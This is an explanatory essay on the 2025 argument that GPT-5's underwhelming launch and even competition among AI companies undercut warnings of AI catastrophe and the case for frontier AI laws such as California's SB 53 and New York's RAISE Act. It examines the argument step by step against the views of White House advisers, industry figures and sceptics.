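# The 2025 AI slowdown argument against AI safety regulation

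## What was released, and what rules were being debated, in August 2025?

The American company OpenAI released its AI system GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. White House AI advisers and some people in industry then made versions of the 2025 AI slowdown argument, which is that GPT-5 and the pace of AI progress that year disproved warnings of AI catastrophe and so weakened the case for regulating the companies that build the most capable AI models. At the time, California and New York each had a bill pending on these models, and Republicans in Washington wanted to stop states from enforcing such laws.

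### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for state legislators in July, includes OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among its examples. It adds that frontier models generally take the most computation to train, which is why bills often use computation or its cost to decide which companies they cover. Frontier regulation imposes legal duties on the developers of these models.

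Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Definitions vary, and the differences can decide whether someone thinks AGI is near. *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The California analysis uses a broader definition from the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts: AI that matches or beats people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A system could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting this one. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

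Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years. The usual explanation for a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. But recursive self-improvement can also produce a slow takeoff. Suppose the first round of improvement takes four months. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, ten rounds take just under eight months, which is a fast takeoff. If each takes nine tenths as long, ten rounds take a little over two years, which is a slow one. People who expect self-improvement can therefore disagree widely about speed.

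OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was using this vocabulary in public two months before GPT-5 came out. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and described AI tools that help researchers build better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also expected the process to feel gradual, like a smooth curve. Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate about the claim on social media.

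### The release of GPT-5

GPT-5 was a system of several models, whereas GPT-4 and its predecessors had each been a single model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), a fast model answered most questions, and a "reasoning" model, which spent extra computation working through a problem before answering, handled the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and whether the user explicitly asked it to think hard. Smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. Subscribers to the Pro plan also got GPT-5 pro, which reasoned for longer. On launch day GPT-5 became the default in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and replaced five older models, including GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models".

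The name GPT-5 alone had raised expectations. The newsletter Understanding AI recalled that GPT-2 was the first language model to write coherent paragraphs on a wide range of topics, that GPT-3 was the first that people could prompt to do many different tasks without retraining it, and that GPT-4 was such a large improvement that competitors needed a year to catch up. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, so the public had waited more than two years for GPT-5.

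Altman raised expectations further. Business Today's *Sam Altman says AI might one day solve questions* (2025) reported a July podcast interview in which he described giving GPT-5 a question he did not understand himself. He said it answered perfectly and "I felt useless relative to the AI." According to Goldman, Altman told journalists the day before the launch that using GPT-5 felt like talking to an expert with a PhD in any topic, and he called it a "significant step" towards AGI. He had been more modest in February, when he announced GPT-5 as a system that would combine OpenAI's existing technology, including o3, and spare users from choosing among models. That was a fair description of the August release, but his later remarks invited people to expect a breakthrough rather than a simpler product.

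The launch went badly. Some of the performance charts in OpenAI's livestream were wrong, which Altman attributed to tired staff working late, according to VentureBeat. The router then broke for "a chunk of the day", and Altman admitted that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Users posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography.

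The loudest complaints, however, were about the sudden removal of the older models. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and found its replacement cold. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* described the reaction as the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option, and it also raised paying users' limits on the reasoning models. Altman told reporters, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

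Most of these were faults in the product and are little evidence of how capable the best version of GPT-5 was, but they affected what people saw of it. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, pointed out that someone asking "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, perhaps within a single conversation (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5 first when its reasoning was set to high, but below GPT-4.1, one of the models it had just replaced, when its reasoning was set to minimal.

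Even at its best, GPT-5 was not far ahead of models people could already use. Transformer's newsletter issue *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published the day after the launch, noted that it performed about as well as o3 on several coding tests and well below Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Commentators quickly drew conclusions about the whole field. François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, saw a "plateau" and thought that gains from simply making models bigger were ending. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the technology, wrote of "diminishing returns".

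How big an advance GPT-5 seemed depended partly on what it was compared with. OpenAI had released improvements continually since GPT-4, including web search, image generation and reasoning models, and users had got used to each in turn. *AI Safety Newsletter #61*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, described GPT-5 as a consolidation of those features and argued that it looked like a step change when compared with the GPT-4 of 2023. GPT-4 could process about eight thousand tokens (fragments of words) at once, roughly a short research paper, while GPT-5 could process 256 thousand, or two to three long novels.

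Another part of the explanation is the amount of computation. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, said that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times more computation in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and that GPT-5 had not, Transformer reported. On this account, nobody should have expected a leap from GPT-5, because OpenAI had not increased the computation by a similar amount. This explanation is good but incomplete. In February 2025 OpenAI had released GPT-4.5, which was much larger than GPT-4. According to Understanding AI, its performance was so disappointing that OpenAI decided not to call it GPT-5. GPT-4.5 was therefore better evidence than GPT-5 for the view that the gains from scale were running out.

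Others liked the release. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* rated the model level with the best on nearly every test and cheap enough to offer to everyone, and predicted that almost all ChatGPT users would be happy with it. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, found GPT-5 slightly above the existing trend. According to Roytburg, Altman told reporters a week after the launch that OpenAI had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them.

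### The rules under debate

Some proposals for regulating frontier AI in the United States would make developers publish safety plans or report serious incidents to the state. Stricter ones would require testing before release, and the strictest would require a license to operate. The leading state bills, pending in California and New York, did not include licensing, though Wesley Hodges and Daniel Cochrane suggested a related idea that August, a "dual charter system" for frontier companies that serve consumers. Republicans in Congress and the White House sought preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law on the same subject.

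California's bill, SB 53, was mainly about disclosure. The July version analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection covered companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have to publish a safety plan, issue a report with each new model and notify the state of critical incidents within 15 days. The bill set no standard for the plans to meet. The committee wanted to add yearly outside audits, starting in 2030. Even with the audits, the requirements were much lighter than those of SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which would have required risk assessments and safeguards before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

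New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act on 12 June but had not yet sent it to the governor. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*, the act required developers to have safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, it also required them to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both bills became law, with changes, by the end of the year. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

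Bills like these were rare. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the states that year, but only about a dozen on AI safety, in nine states. Preempting state AI laws could therefore affect much more than frontier models. In May the House had approved a ten-year moratorium on such laws as part of a budget bill. White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the moratorium, but many Republicans, including 17 governors, opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported. Dean Ball, who left the White House in August, said that President Trump had still called for a preemptive framework after the vote, when announcing the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch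 has serious consequences*.

The pace of AI progress was already part of this debate. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom had asked for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The California analysis of SB 53 also quoted the International AI Safety Report on a dilemma governments face. If they act early, on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be useless, but if they wait, they may be unprepared, for instance for a sudden leap in capabilities. The possibility of sudden leaps was one of the stated reasons for acting early, so evidence that AI does not advance in leaps would somewhat weaken the case for doing so.

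### The argument in steps

Two days after the launch Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported, using a dismissive label for people who think AI could cause catastrophe. Set out in full, the slowdown argument has four steps:

1. AI progress has been slower, or more even across companies, than people who warned of catastrophe predicted.
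2. Their warnings depended on a fast takeoff.
3. So the warnings were wrong.
4. So frontier regulation is unnecessary.

The first step joins two claims that need different evidence. Fleuret and Marcus were talking about how fast AI was improving, while Sacks was talking about how evenly matched the companies were. He praised the "strong improvement" in models in the same post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints. Companies can stay level with one another while all of them speed up. The second step can be checked partly against what people who gave warnings wrote that they expected, but it also depends on the logical question of whether AI could cause a catastrophe without a fast takeoff. Even if both steps are right, the third follows only if the takeoff was due by 2025 or if events have since made it unlikely. Sacks allowed that the situation "could change".

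The fourth step holds only if a fast takeoff was the only good reason for frontier regulation. The sponsor of New York's bill, Gounardes (2025), cited biological weapons and automated crime as other reasons in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. Sacks's post does not mention frontier regulation, so it matters who took that last step and in what words. The following sections test each step in turn, starting with what the White House's advisers claimed.

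## What did the White House's AI advisers claim?

Two advisers made the argument publicly. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the All-In Podcast, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, a technology executive and investor, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. Sacks made the argument at greater length, in a roughly 600-word post on X on 9 August 2025.

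### Sacks's post of 9 August

Sacks began by describing the warnings he thought had proved wrong. He wrote that they were "predicated on" a rapid takeoff to AGI, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He did not name or quote anyone who had predicted this.

He then offered three observations as evidence of the opposite. The leading models scored similarly on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Companies kept overtaking one another with each new release. Models were also becoming specialised, for instance in coding, mathematics or personality, whereas the prediction implied that one model would be best at everything.

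The argument depends mostly on the second observation, that companies kept leapfrogging one another. Sacks added that this "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off", and he was right. If one company's model had been rapidly improving itself in early 2025, a competitor could not have overtaken it a few months later. So leapfrogging shows that no fast takeoff had happened yet. It is much weaker evidence that none will happen, because companies could also be level with one another in the years before a takeoff.

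How much the absence of a fast takeoff by August 2025 should change someone's mind depends on how soon they expected one. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave a fast takeoff a 50% chance of ever happening, including a 5% chance of happening by August 2025. Since it did not happen by then, they should lower the 50% to about 47%. Someone who had put 40 of those 50 percentage points on the period before August 2025 should lower it to about 17%.

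The evidence is stronger against a gradual takeoff. In November Sacks said the failed prediction was that the leader's advantage "would get bigger and bigger", according to the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026). A widening gap should be visible early, and Sacks could fairly point out that nobody had pulled away. Specialisation is harder to judge, because GPT-5 was a set of different models but OpenAI offered it as one general product.

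Sacks thought the situation was safe, even "Goldilocks", partly because five American companies were competing to build the best models. He did not name the five, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, could not tell which he meant and listed eight candidates. Sacks argued, drawing partly on the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, that when many groups have similar AI, they balance one another and no single AGI dominates. The exact number of companies hardly matters to this argument. However, a balance among five companies does not necessarily give the public power.

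Sacks most feared an alliance between one dominant company and the state. He cited the Twitter Files, internal documents about how Twitter moderated posts and dealt with officials, as a sign of how "Trust & Safety" work could turn into government censorship. He thought several strong companies would be harder to control than one. He also expected open-source models to play a large role. He said, without giving a source, that they offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and he wanted more American companies to release them because China had gone "all-in". He expected startups to build specialised products on top of the big companies' models, so no single superintelligence would capture all the value.

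His last group of claims concerned what AI could not do. Models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and people had to supply the context, write detailed prompts, check the output and repeat the process until the result was useful. Srinivasan described AI as working "middle-to-middle", with a person at each end of the job. But a model that never sets its own objectives can still do great harm if a criminal gives it one. Sacks concluded from these limits that predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Lichtenberg countered with a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found a 140% jump in layoffs in July 2025 and connected nearly half of them to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs is weak evidence either way, particularly since employers may blame technology for cuts they would have made anyway.

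The post was more careful than its opening line. Sacks did not claim that AI had stopped advancing, and he praised recent models for their quality, usability and price. He allowed that the situation could change and wrote that there was "no guarantee" the competition would last. The only specific change he described was that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. Axios pointed out that markets can also change after they seem settled, as internet search did when Google came to dominate it. Sacks did not discuss what he would expect to see if a takeoff were still to come.

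Sacks did not mention GPT-5 either, referring only to "the latest releases of AI models", but others made the connection. Transformer treated his post as an early sign that policymakers would pick up a story of slowdown from OpenAI's botched GPT-5 launch. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title "David Sacks is correct". Cowen wrote that he was "quite pleased with GPT-5" but that it did not suggest the extreme scenarios for AI, by which he meant both utopian and destructive ones, were right, "quite the contrary". He did not explain why a model he liked should count against those scenarios, and he drew no conclusion about regulation.

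### Krishnan on "imminent AGI"

Krishnan made a stronger claim than Sacks. In the weeks after GPT-5 came out, he wrote on X that the idea that AGI would arrive soon had distracted people and done harm, and was "now effectively proven wrong".

The remark matched the mood in the industry. On 25 August, Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that technology leaders had largely stopped talking about AGI. Sam Altman, who had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, now thought the term was not useful.

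Whether Krishnan was right depends on what he meant by "imminent", which he did not define. If he meant within a few months, GPT-5 was reasonable evidence for his view. It was OpenAI's flagship product and plainly not AGI, although Altman said the company had better models in reserve. If he meant within three or four years, no product released in August 2025 could have shown that AGI would not arrive in that time. Only the passing of those years, or a good reason to think progress was about to stop, could have shown that. The longer period is the one that matters for legislation, which takes time to pass and come into force. For example, the outside audits that a California committee wanted to add to SB 53 would not have started until 2030.

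Krishnan's reported remarks in September were about competition with China. On 16 September he told a Politico conference that the world should run on American chips and models, and he dismissed fears of unchecked AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). He also said "let them cook" about the AI companies and suggested that state-by-state rules could make the country less competitive, according to Wikipedia's *Sriram Krishnan*. On 17 September he said "the metric is market share" when defining victory in the race, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

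This suggests why the timing of AGI mattered to him, though it isn't an argument about when AGI will arrive. Market share is a sensible measure of success if AI will be an important product for decades. But if AGI were two years away, it would matter much more who built it first and whether they could control it.

### The step from forecasts to rules

Sacks discussed laws on frontier models at length that autumn, though he had not done so in his post. Shortly after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks recalled on his own show, in the All-In Podcast episode *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, that in 2023 and 2024 some people had compared AI to nuclear weapons and AI chips to plutonium. He thought the comparison was wrong because every business and consumer would want AI, and because it was already "highly decentralized", with five major American companies that kept their models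 closed, eight major Chinese models and many startups. He accepted that AI posed a national security risk, but asked how to respond to it when the technology was bound to spread.

His view of SB 53 itself was milder than his tone. He said that if the law's reporting duties were the only issue, it would be red tape and "wouldn't be so bad". But he objected that fifty states might each set up their own reporting system, which would be "a trap for startups". He also called the law "the camel's nose under the tent", because Scott Wiener, its sponsor, and his allies had 17 more AI bills they wanted to pass.

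Neither objection depends on how fast AI is advancing. The first is an argument for a single national law, which could be strict or lenient, and the second is a prediction about politicians. The first also applies poorly to SB 53, because the law was aimed at companies with half a billion dollars in annual revenue, as one of Sacks's co-hosts had just noted.

Sacks connected the failed forecasts to regulation most directly in his interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) dates to 3 November. He said that people worried about existential risk had persuaded President Biden's staff that superintelligence was imminent and that only two or three companies should have it. He said this belief "animated" Biden's executive order on AI and a rule restricting AI chip exports, and that it was "already in the process of being refuted". This is the last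 step of the slowdown argument, that a rule loses its justification if the belief behind it is false.

But Biden's order also had purposes unrelated to a takeoff. Sacks complained in the same interview that it contained about 20 pages on diversity, equity and inclusion. SB 53 likewise covers cyberattacks and biological threats, as Sacks had told his podcast audience a month earlier.

He said the belief in imminent superintelligence "really started to fall apart" in January 2025, before GPT-5, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that showed China was closer behind than Biden's officials had assumed. Krishnan, who had left the government, said in 2026 in Law, disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy* that he and Sacks "came in with a very strong worldview" against the previous administration's focus on existential risk. So GPT-5 probably did not change the advisers' minds about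 regulation, but its release gave them a timely example for a position they already held.

### The case at its strongest

Taken together, these statements make a better case than the claim that one disappointing product disproved a theory. The advisers argued, roughly, that people who compared AI to nuclear weapons wanted drastic measures: a handful of approved companies, licenses for chips and government permission to release a model. Such measures might be justified if one AI could soon escape everyone's control. But the theory behind that fear, they said, implied that one company would pull further and further ahead, and no company had done so nearly three years after ChatGPT came out.

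Sacks also doubted the proposed mechanism, in which companies would build a "virtual AI researcher" and run a million copies of it to reach superintelligence. In the November interview, he called this a "sleight of hand". A researcher has to decide what is worth studying and change direction when an idea fails, which he thought AI could not do. Building a virtual researcher might therefore require AGI, in which case virtual researchers could not be how AGI is first achieved.

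The advisers also argued that regulation would do concrete harm. Companies released new models every three or four months, while government approvals could take months or years. Large companies could hire people to handle the applications, but small startups could not, and China would keep developing AI in the meantime. Sacks thought that officials with power over AI models would eventually use it to control what people read. He considered this the biggest risk of AI, closer to George Orwell's *1984* than to *The Terminator*. Many of the harms that worried legislators were already illegal. A cyberattack, for example, is a crime whether or not the attacker uses AI. The advisers therefore wanted the government to set a single, light national standard and wait for evidence of anything worse. Sacks said he was not against all regulation.

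This version of the argument works only if a serious danger would give governments enough warning to act, and if rules made before then would do more harm than good. It does not require AI progress to be slow.

Sacks's argument about virtual researchers does not rule out that AI could greatly speed up research. He granted that AI might become better than people at parts of a researcher's job, with a human still in charge. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast. If AI did 90% of it, research would go ten times as fast, even if no machine chose its own goals. Sacks was less certain on this point than on most others. He said AI was not on a track of recursive self-improvement "just yet", and he responded to Altman's forecast of automated researchers by 2028 with "I guess we'll see in three years."

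As for the second, most of the costs he described arise when companies need permission to release a model. SB 53 did not require permission, and its safety plans and incident reports would give a government that preferred to wait for evidence some of that evidence. Sacks answered that disclosure was a "stepping stone" to pre-approval. He based this on a lawyer's account of how Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had answered questions after a speech. Even if the account was accurate, it was evidence of what one company wanted, not of what California had enacted.

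### From forecasts to funding

In November Sacks also questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings. He told Andreessen Horowitz that the political left needed a "central organizing catastrophe" to justify control of the economy and of information, and that AI was replacing climate change in that role. He said that failed predictions had discredited the climate warnings, and he suspected the same would be true of the AI warnings "in a few years". That was more cautious than his August statement that the AI warnings had already been wrong.

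About a week later, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) described the claim and the replies to it. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. They included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had been convicted of fraud. By her count, the donors had spent more than $1 billion. Sacks cited a poll as evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked. In the poll, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

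The poll does not show that donations affected Americans' opinions of AI, because China and the United States differ in many other ways that could explain the result, including what the press is free to report. A better test would be whether Americans worry about the same things as the donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that they mostly do not, and that people feared cheating, bias and losing their jobs. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, the Moskovitz-backed foundation that Weiss-Blatt identified as by far the largest donor, said that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view that AI posed unprecedented risks.

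It is still worth knowing who pays for a warning. Most voters and politicians cannot judge the research themselves, as Sacks noted when he dismissed some safety studies as "contrived", so they have to decide whom to trust. But funding is only a reason to check a claim more carefully, and that applies to both sides. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, held stakes in Meta and xAI and moved to sell them when he began advising the White House. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was still quoting the phrase in April, after Sacks had left the post and launched a political fund-raising group focused on AI.

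## Which companies and commentators agreed, and which sceptics still wanted rules?

In late 2025, people held every combination of views on whether AI was advancing quickly and whether it should be regulated. The industry's campaign against state AI laws relied mostly on reasons unrelated to the pace of progress, while some of the people most disappointed by GPT-5 wanted more rules.

### The industry's reasons

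Balaji Srinivasan, from whom Sacks had borrowed, came closest to Sacks's argument. In *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, Srinivasan argued that similar models balance one another, that AI needs a person at the start and end of a job, and that running costs limit it. He allowed that researchers might overcome such limits. He mentioned neither GPT-5 nor regulation. He had already discussed these arguments in *How AI Will Change Politics, War, and Money* (2025), an episode of The a16z Show podcast released ten days before GPT-5.

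On 25 August, less than three weeks after the launch, a group of investors and technology companies announced Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee promised to support candidates who favoured innovation and to resist laws that could slow AI deployment, according to CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down, keep American workers from benefiting and "erect a patchwork of regulation", as Fortune (2025) reported. Its advocacy arm called for a "uniform national approach", according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. None of these reasons depends on AI progress being slow and, if anything,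 delay does more harm when the technology is improving quickly.

OpenAI, whose product had prompted the talk of a slowdown, expected rapid progress and still opposed state regulation, which shows that the pace of AI progress and the case for regulation are separate questions. Altman had written in June that the takeoff had started. According to Fortune, OpenAI, like Andreessen Horowitz, had supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

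Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also argued for speed. In December he told lawmakers that state-by-state regulation would "drag this industry into a halt" and endanger national security, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Webull quoted him at greater length, including his explanation that the United States had to advance AI "as quickly as possible".

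A month later, on the podcast No Priors, Huang came closer to the slowdown argument. He said nobody was close to building a superintelligence and put it on a "biblical" or "galactic" timescale, according to Particle's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rebukes 'AI Doomer' Warnings*. He granted that people who warned about AI said many sensible things, but he thought constant talk of the end of the world was scaring off investment that would make AI safer, PC Gamer reported. He also argued that no company should ask governments for more regulation, because its motives would be conflicted, according to Slashdot. If superintelligence is that distant, there is one less reason for frontier regulation. His objection about motives doesn't depend on the timescale, but it also applies to Nvidia, which sells more chips if AI companies keep expanding.

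In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, the writer Rohit Krishnan connected the change of mood more directly to GPT-5. He wrote that "AI doomers" were waking up, largely because of a growing consensus that GPT-5 "wasn't all that great". He disagreed, calling the model "amazing". His own evidence was that companies had trained models with amounts of computation that governments had once considered dangerous, and no catastrophe had followed. Some were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

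This is a fair criticism of anyone who thought that danger began at a particular amount of computation, but a weaker one of SB 53, which used its threshold only to decide which companies it covered. Krishnan preferred to let engineers make AI safe as they built it, arguing that nobody would buy a car that kept blowing up. That works when the fault harms the buyer, but a criminal who uses AI to commit fraud has no reason to want a safer product.

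Some opponents of new laws said outright that the speed of progress didn't matter. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article that makes a general case for legal restraint, holds that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". That position doesn't depend on whether AI progress is slowing down or speeding up.

### Sceptics who wanted more regulation

Gary Marcus had predicted for years that making AI models bigger would not produce AGI. In *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*, a New York Times opinion article, Marcus (2025) wrote that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". He noted that xAI had given Grok 4 about 100 times as much training as Grok 2 for only a moderate improvement, and that Meta's very large Llama 4 had also disappointed people. He concluded that AGI by 2027 now seemed remote.

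"Decisively" is too strong. GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling because OpenAI had not scaled it up as it had earlier models. Grok 4 is a better test because xAI did increase the training, but Grok 4 easily beat GPT-5 on one set of puzzles, so the extra training may have helped more than Marcus suggested.

Marcus took the opposite position from Sacks on policy. He complained that AI companies had enjoyed "almost zero regulation" and wanted Congress to legislate on harms they had pushed onto the public. He listed misinformation, deepfakes, low-quality AI "slop", cybercrime, copyright infringement, damage to mental health and energy use. He did not endorse a particular bill or explain how the laws should work. He also wanted governments to fund research into alternatives to scaling, drawing on what psychologists and linguists know about the human mind.

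Marcus had wanted such laws before GPT-5. In his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, he objected that AI companies expected citizens "to absorb all the negative externalities" of their products, meaning harms to people other than the buyer and seller (reported in Hendrix, 2024, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*). GPT-5 seems to have added to his case the point that governments could no longer excuse these harms as necessary for an AGI that was about to arrive.

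Most of Marcus's list, however, falls outside frontier regulation. A law on deepfakes or copyright could apply to companies of any size, and cybercrime is the only item that clearly overlaps with SB 53. He also didn't favour every proposal. In May 2026 he co-wrote a commentary for Fortune with a headline about the country's lack of a good way to judge its 1,200 AI bills. His position is good evidence that a sceptic about AGI can want regulation, but not that sceptics supported the bills in California and New York.

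The consultant Said Kaymakci, who advises on AI and the workforce, thought GPT-5 revealed a plateau but still wanted rules for frontier companies. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025), written two weeks after the launch, he said he had never expected to argue for more regulation. He argued that if AGI was far off, OpenAI might have misled investors and the authorities should investigate. If AGI was near, he found that "even more alarming", because a company that could not launch a product without chaos was about to control the most powerful technology in history. He called for independent audits, whistleblower protections and a federal board that could pause or recall dangerous systems.

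A plateau alone would justify only some of Kaymakci's proposals. It would justify punishing false advertising, and perhaps making companies give notice before they withdraw a model that customers rely on. The power to recall a model makes sense only if the plateau might end. But his position is consistent for someone who doesn't know how fast AI will advance, and his proposals would have given the government far more power than SB 53 did.

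### AI as normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the most developed case that AI will change the world slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, four months before GPT-5 was released. By "normal" they meant that people could keep control of AI without drastic measures and that its effects would take decades to spread. The term did not imply that AI was unimportant, since they also counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

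They treat inventing better AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products as separate stages, each with its own speed limits. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly. Adoption can be slow even without such risks. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because they first had to reorganise their buildings and work to suit it.

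This claim differs from the first step of the slowdown argument. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their reasoning applied "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", so it depended little on whether GPT-5 was brilliant or, as it turned out, disappointing. More tentatively, they also rejected a fast takeoff, because they expected AI to take over AI research gradually.

Narayanan and Kapoor preferred a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. Many of the measures they proposed would help whether or not superintelligence was coming. These "no regret" policies, as they called them, included transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Safety plans and incident reports, the core of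 SB 53, fit this list well. The pair also favoured competition and open-weight models, so that defenders everywhere would have good AI. They admitted that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advised governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

They opposed nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI, for instance through licenses or a ban on open-weight models. Because knowledge of how to build AI was already widespread and the cost of training kept falling, they expected enforcement to become steadily harsher. They also thought nonproliferation would leave society dependent on a few companies' models, and a flaw in one could affect everyone who used it.

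They doubted that restrictions on models would stop much misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it is for marketing or fraud, so spam filters and secure browsers offer better protection. They also argued that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They counted forecasts of AI catastrophe among these beliefs, since nobody can reliably calculate the odds.

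Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, that slow adoption does little to prevent misuse. A criminal can use a new tool without waiting for a hospital or factory to reorganise. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on governments paying for better defences. They conceded that governments had so far done too little. They still preferred resilience to restrictions on what companies could release, but they considered voluntary testing before release a fairly modest step that could give defenders time to prepare.

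Other people drew conclusions from the idea of normal technology that the industry would not have liked, since ordinary technologies can face heavy regulation. A reviewer for Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, noted that the argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali compared the companies that supply AI's computing power to the railroads that once controlled the transport of coal. He proposed the traditional remedies, including rules against favouring some customers over others and, if necessary, breaking companies up.

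### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group predicted that recursive self-improvement would begin within two to ten years and disputed several parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

It argued that the most eager users determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals might be slow to install a sepsis tool, but one study had found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. AI companies can also use their own new models immediately. This is the group's strongest point, because a takeoff would start inside those companies, which face few of the barriers that slow down a hospital or factory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research will run short of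 real-world experience, which a laboratory cannot supply. They have also said that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

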